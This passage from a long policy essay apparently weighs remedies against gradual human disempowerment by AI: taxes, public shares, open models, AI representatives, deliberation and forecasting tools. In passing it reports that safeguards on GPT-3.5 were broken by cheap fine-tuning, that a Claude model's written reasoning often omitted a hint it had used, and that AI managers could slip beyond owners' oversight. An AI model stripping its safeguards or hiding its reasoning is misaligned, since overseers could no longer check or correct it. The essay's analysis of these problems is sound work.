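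Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that these measures would help much. Commenting on Douglas's post, he argued that full automation would soon follow anyway, so at best they would delay it slightly or make workers somewhat more productive beforehand. He also thought the most effective way to make AI more useful to people was to improve its general abilities, which would speed up automation too. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he added that companies already had huge incentives to make AI useful to workers.

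Douglas accepted that full automation was likely eventually, but he thought it would be valuable to extend the period when a person with AI can still outperform AI alone, which he considered a crucial time for doing useful things. He also suspected that companies were building general agents because they were an obvious target, not because they were the best one. Laine argued similarly in reply to Greenblatt, estimating that culture and chance accounted for closer to 50% than 5% of the race towards such agents. Another commenter answered that over 99% of the value comes from replacing people, because most of the savings arrive only when nobody has to stay to handle the exceptions.

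Greenblatt is probably right that the delay would be short, and the spread of agents since 2025 supports him. But even a short delay could matter a great deal if people used it to win something lasting, such as a change in tax or company law. Workers are in a much better position to demand such a change while they can still strike than after employers stop needing them.

### Spreading AI itself

Drago and Laine also want people to have powerful AI of their own. They propose cheap models, easy ways to adapt a model to a small firm's knowledge, and computers that let people run models without a large company's permission. In the longer run, each person would have AI systems that earn money for them.

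Price matters in this plan. Drago and Laine imagine an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year. A company could afford one to replace an employee, but most employees couldn't afford one to start a rival business. Drago and Laine hope that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, will push prices down.

Open-weight models are now close to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A small firm can therefore use a model nearly as good as the one its largest competitor rents.

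Such a model is too large to run on most home computers. The files of an earlier version, Kimi K3, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index, a larger shortfall than the months-long gap between open and closed models implied. Most people will have to rent a large open model from a hosting company, but they can switch hosts if one raises its price, which they can't do with a closed model.

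So far, wide use of open-weight models has not spread revenue widely. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open-weight. But closed providers took 96% of the model revenue there between May and September 2025, the latest period for which Tom's Hardware gives a figure.

A small gap also does little for people who live by working. If a planner at Hammer Co. can download an excellent model, the owner can too, and may then no longer need the planner. Open models usefully weaken the AI companies' power over their customers, but they don't make an employer need its staff. Drago and Laine compare bronze, which was scarce and let a small elite with bronze weapons dominate everyone else, with cheap iron, which later armed whole populations and spread power more widely. But iron weapons still needed soldiers to carry them, while AI agents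 may be able to work without people.

Spreading AI could also help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power station. Drago and Laine would prepare for this first, for example by screening DNA orders and checking wastewater for new viruses. Greenblatt thinks releasing every powerful model would be very dangerous, and would rather require companies to let outsiders customise models under supervision.

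Companies and governments have adopted parts of this remedy. Several developers release their models' weights. India's government gives local AI developers access to publicly funded computing, as Kalash (2026) describes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* But the released models come from a few firms, which could stop releasing them.

### Replacing lost wages with taxes

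If AI takes over most work anyway, governments could tax the people who profit and pay everyone else. Suppose a country's total income is 100. Workers get 60 in wages and owners get 40 from capital, such as shares, buildings and machines. AI then cuts wages to 20, and capital income rises to 80. To replace the 40 that workers lost, the government would need to tax capital income at 50% (40 ÷ 80).

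| | Before | After, without the tax | After, with a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Payments from the state | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Owners' income after tax | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Share of workers' income that comes from the state | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The tax puts everyone's income back where it started, but if owners hide or move a fifth of their income, only 64 is left to tax, and the rate has to be 62.5% to have the same effect. The main international agreement sets a minimum tax of only 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, with special treatment for American ones. A country that charged 50% alone would therefore give owners a strong reason to leave. The tax might also reduce investment, which the table doesn't include.

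Growth makes the payments easier to afford, but only if the aim is to restore workers' old income rather than their old share of the total. Suppose AI doubles total income from 100 to 200, of which workers get 40 and owners 160. Restoring workers' old income of 60 takes a 12.5% tax on owners' income. Restoring their old 60% share, which is now 120, still takes 50%. A government could choose the lower rate and truthfully say that nobody was poorer, even though workers' share of income had fallen from 60% to 30%.

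Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates. This would require defining AI revenue, and the obvious definition, money paid for AI software, would miss most of the gains. In the earlier example of Hammer Co.'s planner, a 50% tax on the $2,000 paid for the software would raise $1,000. If the $78,000 saved becomes profit, a 50% tax on profits would raise $39,000 and wouldn't require defining AI.

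No large economy has adopted a general tax on AI revenue. South Korea came fairly close to taxing automation in 2017, when its government announced a smaller tax break for companies that invested in it. American tax policy mostly favours automation. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at only about 5%. In 2025, Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. Taxing labour and capital more equally would give firms less reason to replace people with machines that are only slightly cheaper, but it wouldn't save the planner's job, because the software costs so little.

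### The shifted burden

In the last row of the table, workers get two-thirds of their income from the state, so the burden of looking after them has moved from the market to politics. Kulveit and colleagues call this problem a shifted burden.

Meanwhile, the government depends less on workers. Suppose the government in the example also spends 30 on courts, schools and the army. Before AI, it raises this with a 30% tax on all income, so workers pay 18 and keep 42, while owners pay 12 and keep 28. To keep everyone at those levels after wages fall to 20, the government has to collect 52 from owners, or 65% of their income. It spends 30 of this on services and pays 22 to workers, who now pay no tax. Workers' share of tax revenue has fallen from 60% to zero.

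Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would also gain economic leverage over people. It could cut the payments, or pay only those who stayed away from protests. People could no longer respond with a tax strike, because they would have no taxes to withhold.

Alaska is a mild example of this. The state has no income tax and relies largely on oil and on the investments of its Permanent Fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. But they could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends.

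Pensioners are a stronger reason for optimism. In many countries they do little paid work and get much of their income from the state, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions because older people vote in large numbers. So losing the power to strike doesn't always leave people helpless. However, pensioners live in countries that still need most adults to work, and their children and grandchildren pay taxes and serve in the police.

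Kulveit and colleagues would also use the tax to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Paying people to approve whatever software produces protects their income, but subsidies for human judges and police officers would also protect some of people's power, because judges and officers can refuse an unlawful order. A government could fund these jobs from its ordinary budget, although a rival government that automated its police would spend less.

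### Giving people a share

Ownership might avoid part of the shifted burden, because owners have a legal claim that doesn't depend on next year's budget. The best-known early proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a threshold such as 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion a year at the time. For comparison, the oil company Saudi Aramco made $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest yearly profits ever. A company might agree early, while such profits seem unlikely and signing costs almost nothing, but it would have a strong reason to look for a way out if they became likely.

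No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' profits and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that the company was already changing its structure to remove the cap, and it completed the change that October. The non-profit got about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the board, but lost its claim to profits above the cap.

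The later proposals mostly give shares to the public through the state. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). By July the company was in talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares, possibly for an Alaska-style fund, according to Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI*. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill went much further, proposing a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

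Sanders's fund would hold about $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4% yearly return would pay each person about $820 a year. At the same return, a 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would pay each American about $6 a year. These sums might grow as AI took over more work, but they couldn't replace a wage now. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that technology companies differ too much from oil to be compared with Norway's fund. For example, an AI company could move abroad, unlike oil under the seabed, and a competitor might overtake it and leave its shares worth little.

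Governments have adopted some related measures. In 2025, the United States took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $11.1 billion in public support. The same year, Congress created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 at age 18. According to a report that was unconfirmed as of July 2026, India's government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public help. In the United States, a public fund of AI shares was still a proposal in October 2026.

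Hardly any of this would give citizens control. The Intel stake came without board seats, and Kalash describes small public stakes in AI companies that would carry no votes. Such shares pay money but don't let their holders block a company's decisions. A large stake with voting rights could block them, but the government would cast the votes. Thubron also mentions critics who worry that the state would be regulating companies it partly owned. If the state depended on their dividends, its finances would start to look like Saudi Arabia's, and it would lose money whenever it slowed automation. A trust with members elected directly by citizens might avoid this, but those citizens would still have to understand what the companies were doing.

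### Would ownership keep people in charge?

Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that people would keep their power even if they owned everything. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats in England and elsewhere controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They should have been ideally placed to own the new factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, often peacefully. In 1911, Britain's House of Lords lost its power to block budgets after rejecting one that taxed land.

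Millidge gives five reasons why this could happen to people who own capital when AI takes over the economy.

1. New kinds of capital appear. Factories grew much faster than farms, and AI systems or computing power may grow faster than today's assets.
2. Nobody can buy a share of everything. Most growth comes from new firms, which ordinary investors usually can't buy. Anthropic, for example, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, when it was already worth more than a trillion dollars.
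3. Owners can't capture all the gains, because they don't know what each new business will be worth. AI systems able to hold money could build up wealth from what was left over.
4. Small losses compound. If newcomers take 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half each time, the original share falls below 1% after seven.
5. Managers know far more than shareholders. The difference would be greater if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any owner could follow.

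Several commenters objected that many heirs of the nobility are still rich. Another replied that this was true only of the few who had kept their titles, since landowners had once made up perhaps 1% of Europe's population. Either way, the objection is mostly about income, and an heir can live comfortably without having political power. Millidge himself expects people who own capital to live better than now while their share of the economy shrinks.

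The most serious objection is that aristocrats depended on industrialists who wanted to get rich themselves, whereas an aligned AI system would work entirely for its owner. This objection, Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, especially weakens Millidge's third and fifth reasons. Giving everyone shares early would extend the protection that aligned AI gives owners to people who now have no assets, so people may need both ownership and aligned AI to keep their bargaining power.

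### Grading the economic remedies

The second column separates income from power.

| Remedy | What it protects | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that works best with people | Both, for a while | Developers sell tools that leave decisions to users | Users still improve the result | Less automation; firms use the tools to cut staff | Fully automated rivals may win | In use |
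| Tests of human–AI teams | Neither directly | A university compares AI alone with AI and a person | Published gains from adding the person | Paid participants; developers publish only team scores | Works for any available model | Ready to adopt |
| Open-weight models and public computing | Some of both | Developers release models; governments fund computing | Outsiders can run the models | Misuse; few can afford the hardware | One release can serve everyone | In use |
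| Equal taxes on labour and equipment | Both, where costs are close | A legislature changes its tax rates | Similar effective rates | Less investment; firms relabel spending | Some investment moves abroad | Ready to adopt |
| Tax on AI revenue | Income | A tax authority tests a definition | Tax returns match audits | Cheap AI escapes; firms relabel products | Sales may move abroad | Needs research first |
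| Higher capital taxes with payments to all | Income | A legislature raises existing taxes | Public accounts | Less investment; hidden profits | Capital may leave | Ready to adopt |
| Subsidised human work in key services | Both, if staff can refuse orders | A ministry funds posts for judges or police | Staff lists and records of refusals | Higher wage bill; people sign for form's sake | Works at home, at a cost | Ready to adopt |
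| Windfall Clause | Income | An AI company signs a contract | A published, enforceable contract | Cheap until profits arrive; the company restructures | Binds only the signer | Ready to adopt |
| Investment accounts for citizens | Income | A treasury pays into them | Account records | Public money; people sell when they can | Works in one country | In use |
| Public shares in AI developers | Income; power only with votes | A government and a company agree on a stake | A share register | Conflict with regulation; the company moves | Works for companies that take part | Ready to adopt |

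A government that wants to protect power as well as income should probably begin by funding human judges and police, which it already has the authority to do. They can refuse an order even if nobody else's work is needed. Taxes and shares can support everyone else, but they will be much easier to win while most voters can still go on strike.

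## AI representatives, better voting and forecasting tools

Landlords, insurers and ministries can pay lawyers and analysts to argue for what they want, while most people have to argue for themselves, usually in their spare time. Kulveit and colleagues would use AI to narrow this gap. Their third group of remedies includes AI representatives, faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and AI outputs that people can understand, and better forecasting tools. These mostly give people something new instead of taking something away, so there is less reason to evade them than a limit or a tax.

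### How an AI representative would work

Suppose a landlord wants to raise a tenant's rent from $1,500 to $1,650 a month. Her representative would work in five steps.

1. It asks what matters to her, such as whether she would rather pay more or move, and reads her lease.
2. She sets limits. It may accept up to $1,560 for a one-year lease, but has to ask her about anything else.
3. It advises her on what to write to the landlord, or negotiates with him (or his software) directly.
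4. It reports the result, including every offer and what it gave up.
5. She corrects it. For example, she would have paid more for a new boiler, so next year it should ask for one.

In December 2025, Anthropic tried the first three steps with real goods (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and every employee got $100 to spend. Their AI agents then haggled with one another without asking anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Of those surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which a quick request for approval would probably have prevented.

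Asking for approval can also make results worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that acted alone. All three used the same AI model, and players could ignore them. Afterwards, 44% wanted the adviser again and 19% wanted the delegate. Yet groups with the delegate achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% for earlier groups without AI. The adviser and coach brought no clear improvement, partly because players replaced good suggestions with cautious, even swaps.

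The delegate's advantage might be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, while a tenant has days to think about a lease. An adviser therefore seems the better choice for her, though she could leave the weekly groceries to a delegate.

### When one side has a better model

Anthropic ran the market four times at once without its employees' knowledge. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same seller sold a broken bicycle to the same buyer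 for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

People with the weaker model did not notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was even, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This is a serious problem for the fifth step, because a tenant can't correct a representative if she doesn't know it did badly.

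*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps among older models bargaining over cars, electronics and houses. Against a strong model, weak models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers than a strong model did, and got 7% to 14% less as sellers. One small model exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

Some newer results instead suggest that a more capable or better-informed agent may simply concede more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 made more balanced deals as a buyer than two smaller OpenAI models did, leaving more of the gain to the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had the same model play buyer and seller. With each of five models, sellers that had more information than the buyer still got well under half of the gain. But a company could train its own model to bargain harder, which few tenants could do.

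The user's skill may matter too. For *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents. They report that results were, if anything, more unequal than when people bargained directly. They call the skill involved "machine fluency", a term quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

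An AI representative may even get a worse offer than the person it represents would, because the other side knows it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players offered about 3.2 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.5 to opponents labelled as AI delegates.

A consumer organisation could repeat Anthropic's comparison to show the public how AI representatives differ. It could have each product negotiate the same hundred invented leases and publish the resulting rents.

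### Greenblatt's proposal: let outsiders train the model

Ryan Greenblatt proposed mandatory interoperability in May 2025, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. AI companies would have to let outsiders customise their models. A tenants' union, for example, could fine-tune a leading company's model, training it further on the union's own examples so that it put tenants first. Other groups could offer their own versions, and people would choose one they trusted.

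The developer would have to do three things:

- let customers retrain the whole model, using their own measure of a good answer, and attach tools that read its internal activity;
- let independent inspectors check this access, or give the model to secure third parties that would provide it;
- sell the access without terms that let the company control what customers do, apart from rules against serious misuse such as making biological weapons.

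This differs from releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can take released weights back. Under Greenblatt's proposal, the weights would stay on secure computers and customers would rent access. The operator could block dangerous requests, and the developer could still make about as much money. Greenblatt compares the proposal to Chromium, the shared software on which several companies build web browsers.

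The training access looks feasible. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, began selling something similar in October 2025, although for models whose weights were already public. Preventing misuse is harder. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An operator would need a separate filter that customers couldn't retrain, and it would have to work on models altered in ways nobody had predicted.

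One reader doubted that fine-tuning would help at all. He argued that models are already trained to be helpful and can read a user's documents without further training. He also argued that fine-tuning would not reduce AI companies' profits or give the public the more advanced models they keep for themselves. Another reader replied that competition among firms selling customised versions might push prices down, and that people could safely use models too dangerous to release. Greenblatt would deal with the companies' head start separately, by pressing them to release new models more often.

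An ordinary model can probably handle most leases. Customisation matters more when the developer has an interest in the outcome. For example, a company that sells software to landlords should not be the only one to decide how hard a tenant's AI representative bargains.

### What if states and firms have stronger representatives?

Greenblatt thinks good AI representatives would mostly solve the problem if people got them before losing power. The representatives could invest people's savings as skillfully as anyone else's are invested, as in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, and warn voters when a democracy was about to stop being accountable to them.

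One reader asked why the result would favour people if the government ran tens of thousands of stronger systems. He expected those systems to talk his own representative into whatever the government wanted. Greenblatt had decided not to spend much time on the comments and left this one unanswered.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, developed the objection. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also relies on human thinking. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can buy far more thinking than the person can. Its systems can also share information and follow one plan, while personal representatives each serve a different client. Kulveit still expects representatives to help somewhat, but he thinks people also need a state that is on their side.

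Another commenter on Greenblatt's post thought AI representatives would come too late. While AI is still fairly weak, it helps skilled people with time and money more than it helps a tired worker. By the time it is good enough to make up for the worker's disadvantages, the worker may have no bargaining power left.

The best reply in that discussion was that powerful companies, parties and agencies want different things and need allies to change a law. A tenant's representative might find an ally in a builder who wants to put up more flats, or in a party short of votes. A reader of *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* suggested that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have these representatives debate under fixed rules, in a parliament as large as the population. This would remove the inequality, but people would depend on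 the government to keep the system fair.

The effect of this inequality also depends on how an institution makes decisions. In an election, each voter has one vote, however expensive her model is. Her representative only has to inform her accurately that a bill would end rent control, whereas in a negotiation or a lawsuit it would have to outperform the landlords' representative. Representatives should therefore help people most where they already have equal formal rights, and least where they must bargain and have nothing to withhold.

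### Getting past the platforms

An AI representative is of little use if websites can block it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect large internet companies to offer agents that serve the companies' interests, for example by favouring their products. They want "agent advocates" that answer only to the user. This would require public access to computing and independent models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking competitors. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies providing agents may not serve users either.

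American courts have begun to deal with this. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop on a customer's behalf. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted a temporary ban on the tool. The judges found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because the browser ran on the customer's own machine, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. But shops can still forbid agents in their terms of service and try to block them technically, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

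A legislature could go further and require large platforms to admit a customer's chosen agent. The European Union has a similar rule for banks, which must give licensed outside companies access to a customer's payment account if the customer agrees.

### Faster and more representative decisions

When a city consults its residents, it often hears mainly from those who are free on a weekday evening. AI can collect many more opinions and look for common ground. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such system, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain. People in small groups each wrote their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the likely favourites. The group criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

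Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The system's advantage over human mediators was small, but one system can run thousands of discussions at once. The trial did not test whether participants gained any influence, because no official had to act on the statements.

Other consultations have been more closely tied to real decisions. In 2015, Taiwan's government consulted the public on how to regulate Uber using Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote on each other's short statements. The results helped to shape new rules. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a number equal to about a tenth of the city's population, voted on around 4,000 ideas for its future, which Google's AI helped to summarise. However, the participants were self-selected, and officials could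 ignore the results. A council could give such a consultation more force by promising in advance to hold a formal vote on the ten most popular ideas, after checking their popularity with a random sample of residents.

AI representatives might also vote on people's behalf, which would make hundreds of public votes a year practical. In 2024, Jairo Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies. The models predicted a person's other choices correctly about 69% to 76% of the time, and were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people. A representative this accurate would get roughly one vote in four wrong. It would be safer for the AI to recommend a vote and let the person cast it.

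Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI shapes what people want, faster voting turns those wants into law sooner. A second vote some months after the first might help against short campaigns, since the persuasive effect of a single AI conversation had mostly faded after about ten months. But it would not help against a change in values over many years, because both votes would reflect that change. Kulveit later called the neglect of where preferences come from the Achilles heel of almost all purely economic remedies.

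### Laws and AI outputs that people can follow

If a tenant can understand her lease only through an AI representative, she can't check what the representative tells her. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want AI systems or their outputs to meet a high standard of understandability, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own.

European law already does this for some individual decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that people in her position have a right to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. Legislation itself is often exempt from such requirements. The American Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly for the public but exempts regulations.

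A parliament could test a bill before voting on it. It might give 200 randomly chosen adults the text and five short cases, ask them how the law would apply, and publish the share who answered correctly. If most of them answered incorrectly, the drafters would have to rewrite the bill.

Explanations of AI decisions also need to be tested for accuracy, because a clear explanation may be false. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a customer a loan, and the stated reason is a missed payment. An inspector could remove the missed payment from her file and run the system again. If it still refuses her, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

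### Do better forecasts give people influence?

Kulveit and colleagues also propose forecasting tools, so that people can see where things are heading and change course. AI forecasters have improved quickly. In June 2025, Metaculus published one set of results under the heading "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In its Summer 2025 Cup, a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the latest cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

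Winning one tournament can be partly luck, but a separate test had a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own changing set of questions.

Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on such questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier, and experts thought it was still behind the best human forecasters.

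Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a crime wave threatens a city in half of all years, and the city hires extra police mainly in those years.

| | Crime wave threatens | Ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the city hires extra police | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that crime rises if it does | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that crime rises if it does not | 80% | 20% |

Extra police reduce the risk of rising crime whether or not a crime wave threatens. But a crime wave threatens in 80% of the years with extra police, so crime rises in 50% of those years (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with only 32% of the years without extra police. If a forecaster correctly reported these figures and a council took them as the effect of hiring police, the council would make the city less safe. Conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will follow if a policy goes ahead, can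 mislead in the same way.

Forecasts also help whoever gets them first. A co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen told AFP that hedge funds were the quickest buyers (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, The Straits Times). He expected AI would soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little profit for small investors without expensive tools.

A forecast helps people only if they can still act on it. For example, a warning that Hammer Co. will probably automate helps its workers only while they can still strike. A parliamentary office could therefore buy forecasts about each major bill from several companies and publish them before the vote, along with each company's past accuracy. Citizens would then get the same warning as ministers, in time to act on it.

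### Grading the tools

| Remedy | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that shop for a person | Companies sell them; users set limits | Records of purchases | Fees; platforms block them | Works for its user | In use |
| AI representatives against firms and states | Researchers test bargaining between unequal models | Weaker sides get fair results in repeated tests | Computing; richer parties buy better models | Helps its user somewhat | Needs research first |
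| Public comparison of representatives | A consumer organisation gives each the same cases | Published results | Cheap; developers tune models for the test | One organisation can do it | Ready to adopt |
| Mandatory interoperability | Researchers test filters that survive retraining | Independent customers can retrain leading models safely | Security and inspection; developers offer limited access | Works where the law applies; developers may withdraw | Needs research first |
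| Access to platforms for users' agents | A legislature requires it of large platforms | Test agents can complete purchases | Fraud checks; platforms slow agents down | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
| AI-assisted deliberation | A council runs a consultation and promises to vote on the results | Public votes on the leading ideas | Cheap; organised groups flood it | Works in one city | In use, mostly as advice |
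| AI that votes for people | Researchers compare its votes with people's own | Few errors, spread evenly across groups | Privacy; whoever trains it can tilt the votes | One city could test it | Needs research first |
| Understandable laws | A parliament tests bills on ordinary readers | Published scores | Slower drafting; details move to other documents | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
| Reliable explanations of AI decisions | Researchers change the stated reason and rerun the system | The decision changes as the explanation predicts | Access to the system; partial explanations pass | Works for each system tested | Needs research first |
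| Public forecasts | A parliamentary office buys and publishes them | A public record of accuracy | Fees; officials ignore them | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
| Forecasts of what a policy would cause | Researchers compare forecasts with randomised trials | Accurate predictions of the trials' results | Slow; few policies have trials | Research still useful | Needs research first |
| Institutions that survive human obsolescence | Nobody named, with no stated first step | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Only an aim |

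Kulveit and colleagues give only one line to the last entry, another of their proposals for strengthening human influence. For an organisation with a small budget, comparing AI representatives is probably the best place to start. People are beginning to let AI agents buy and sell for them, and Anthropic's employees could not tell when their agents were getting them a worse deal.

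## Research on aligning whole societies rather than single AI systems

AI representatives that each serve their user well can still do harm together. Suppose a town's clinic releases 200 appointments online each morning, and 1,000 residents have each told an AI assistant to get one as early as possible. The clinic's website can answer 500 requests a second. If every assistant checks once a minute, the site gets about 17 requests a second and works well. But an assistant that checks more often is more likely to get an appointment, so residents tell theirs to speed up. Once all of them check every second, the site gets twice the traffic it can handle and stalls for everybody. Every assistant has done what its user asked, and a resident who told hers to check less often would only have reduced her own chance of an appointment.

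*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case that has already happened. Programs that gather training data for AI companies competed so hard to download from small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

Preventing such results is part of "ecosystem alignment", the fourth group of remedies in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which covers research on whole societies. They expect this research to draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. They also think the other three groups depend on it, because nobody can choose the right limit or indicator without knowing its purpose. If the clinic wants to treat all residents equally, it could allow each of them one request a minute. If it wants to see the sickest people first, it should have a nurse rank the requests, so that the speed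 of the assistants no longer matters.

This is right about the choice between remedies, but not everything else has to wait. People can see that a crashed website helps no one without having a theory of the good society, and they can agree to keep decisions reversible while they still disagree about long-term goals.

### Futures to aim for, and cases from the past

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas turned the idea into a list of research projects, published as *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. According to a later edit to the post, seven arrived. That is a modest response, but the count excludes anyone who started work without writing to him, and the post doesn't record what became of the seven plans.

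Douglas himself was mainly interested in finding futures that are coherent, feasible and good. He expects a trade-off between feasibility and goodness, and thinks people should at least consider a future in which nobody builds artificial general intelligence. His method is to work backwards from the future to the steps it requires. For example, if people should still be able to replace AI judges in 2045, law schools have to be training human judges in 2030. A finished result would specify who can decide what in such a society, and why no powerful group would gain by breaking the arrangement.

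This research has so far produced more meetings than designs. After a workshop in July 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, said he hoped more people would realise there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that the event might instead suggest that experts had the problem under control (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", those who would use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo proposed that people aim for relationships that are unequal but healthy, like a child's with a parent.

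The early writers have joined this research. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced talks by Christiano, on "A typical, reasonably-good future", and by Critch and Krueger for a third workshop in May 2026. A 2026 workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also accepted Sahoo's simulation of institutions that keep delegating to AI.

The historical project would study how and why power moved in earlier upheavals. Douglas's candidate cases include Japan's Meiji Restoration, the East India Company's rule in India, the decline of the British aristocracy and the spread of the printing press. For each case, a historian would trace who gained and lost influence over the economy, the state and culture. To be useful, the study would have to identify conditions under which a group kept its power after others stopped needing it. It would therefore have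 to include cases where the group succeeded, which Clarke's 2020 search failed to do.

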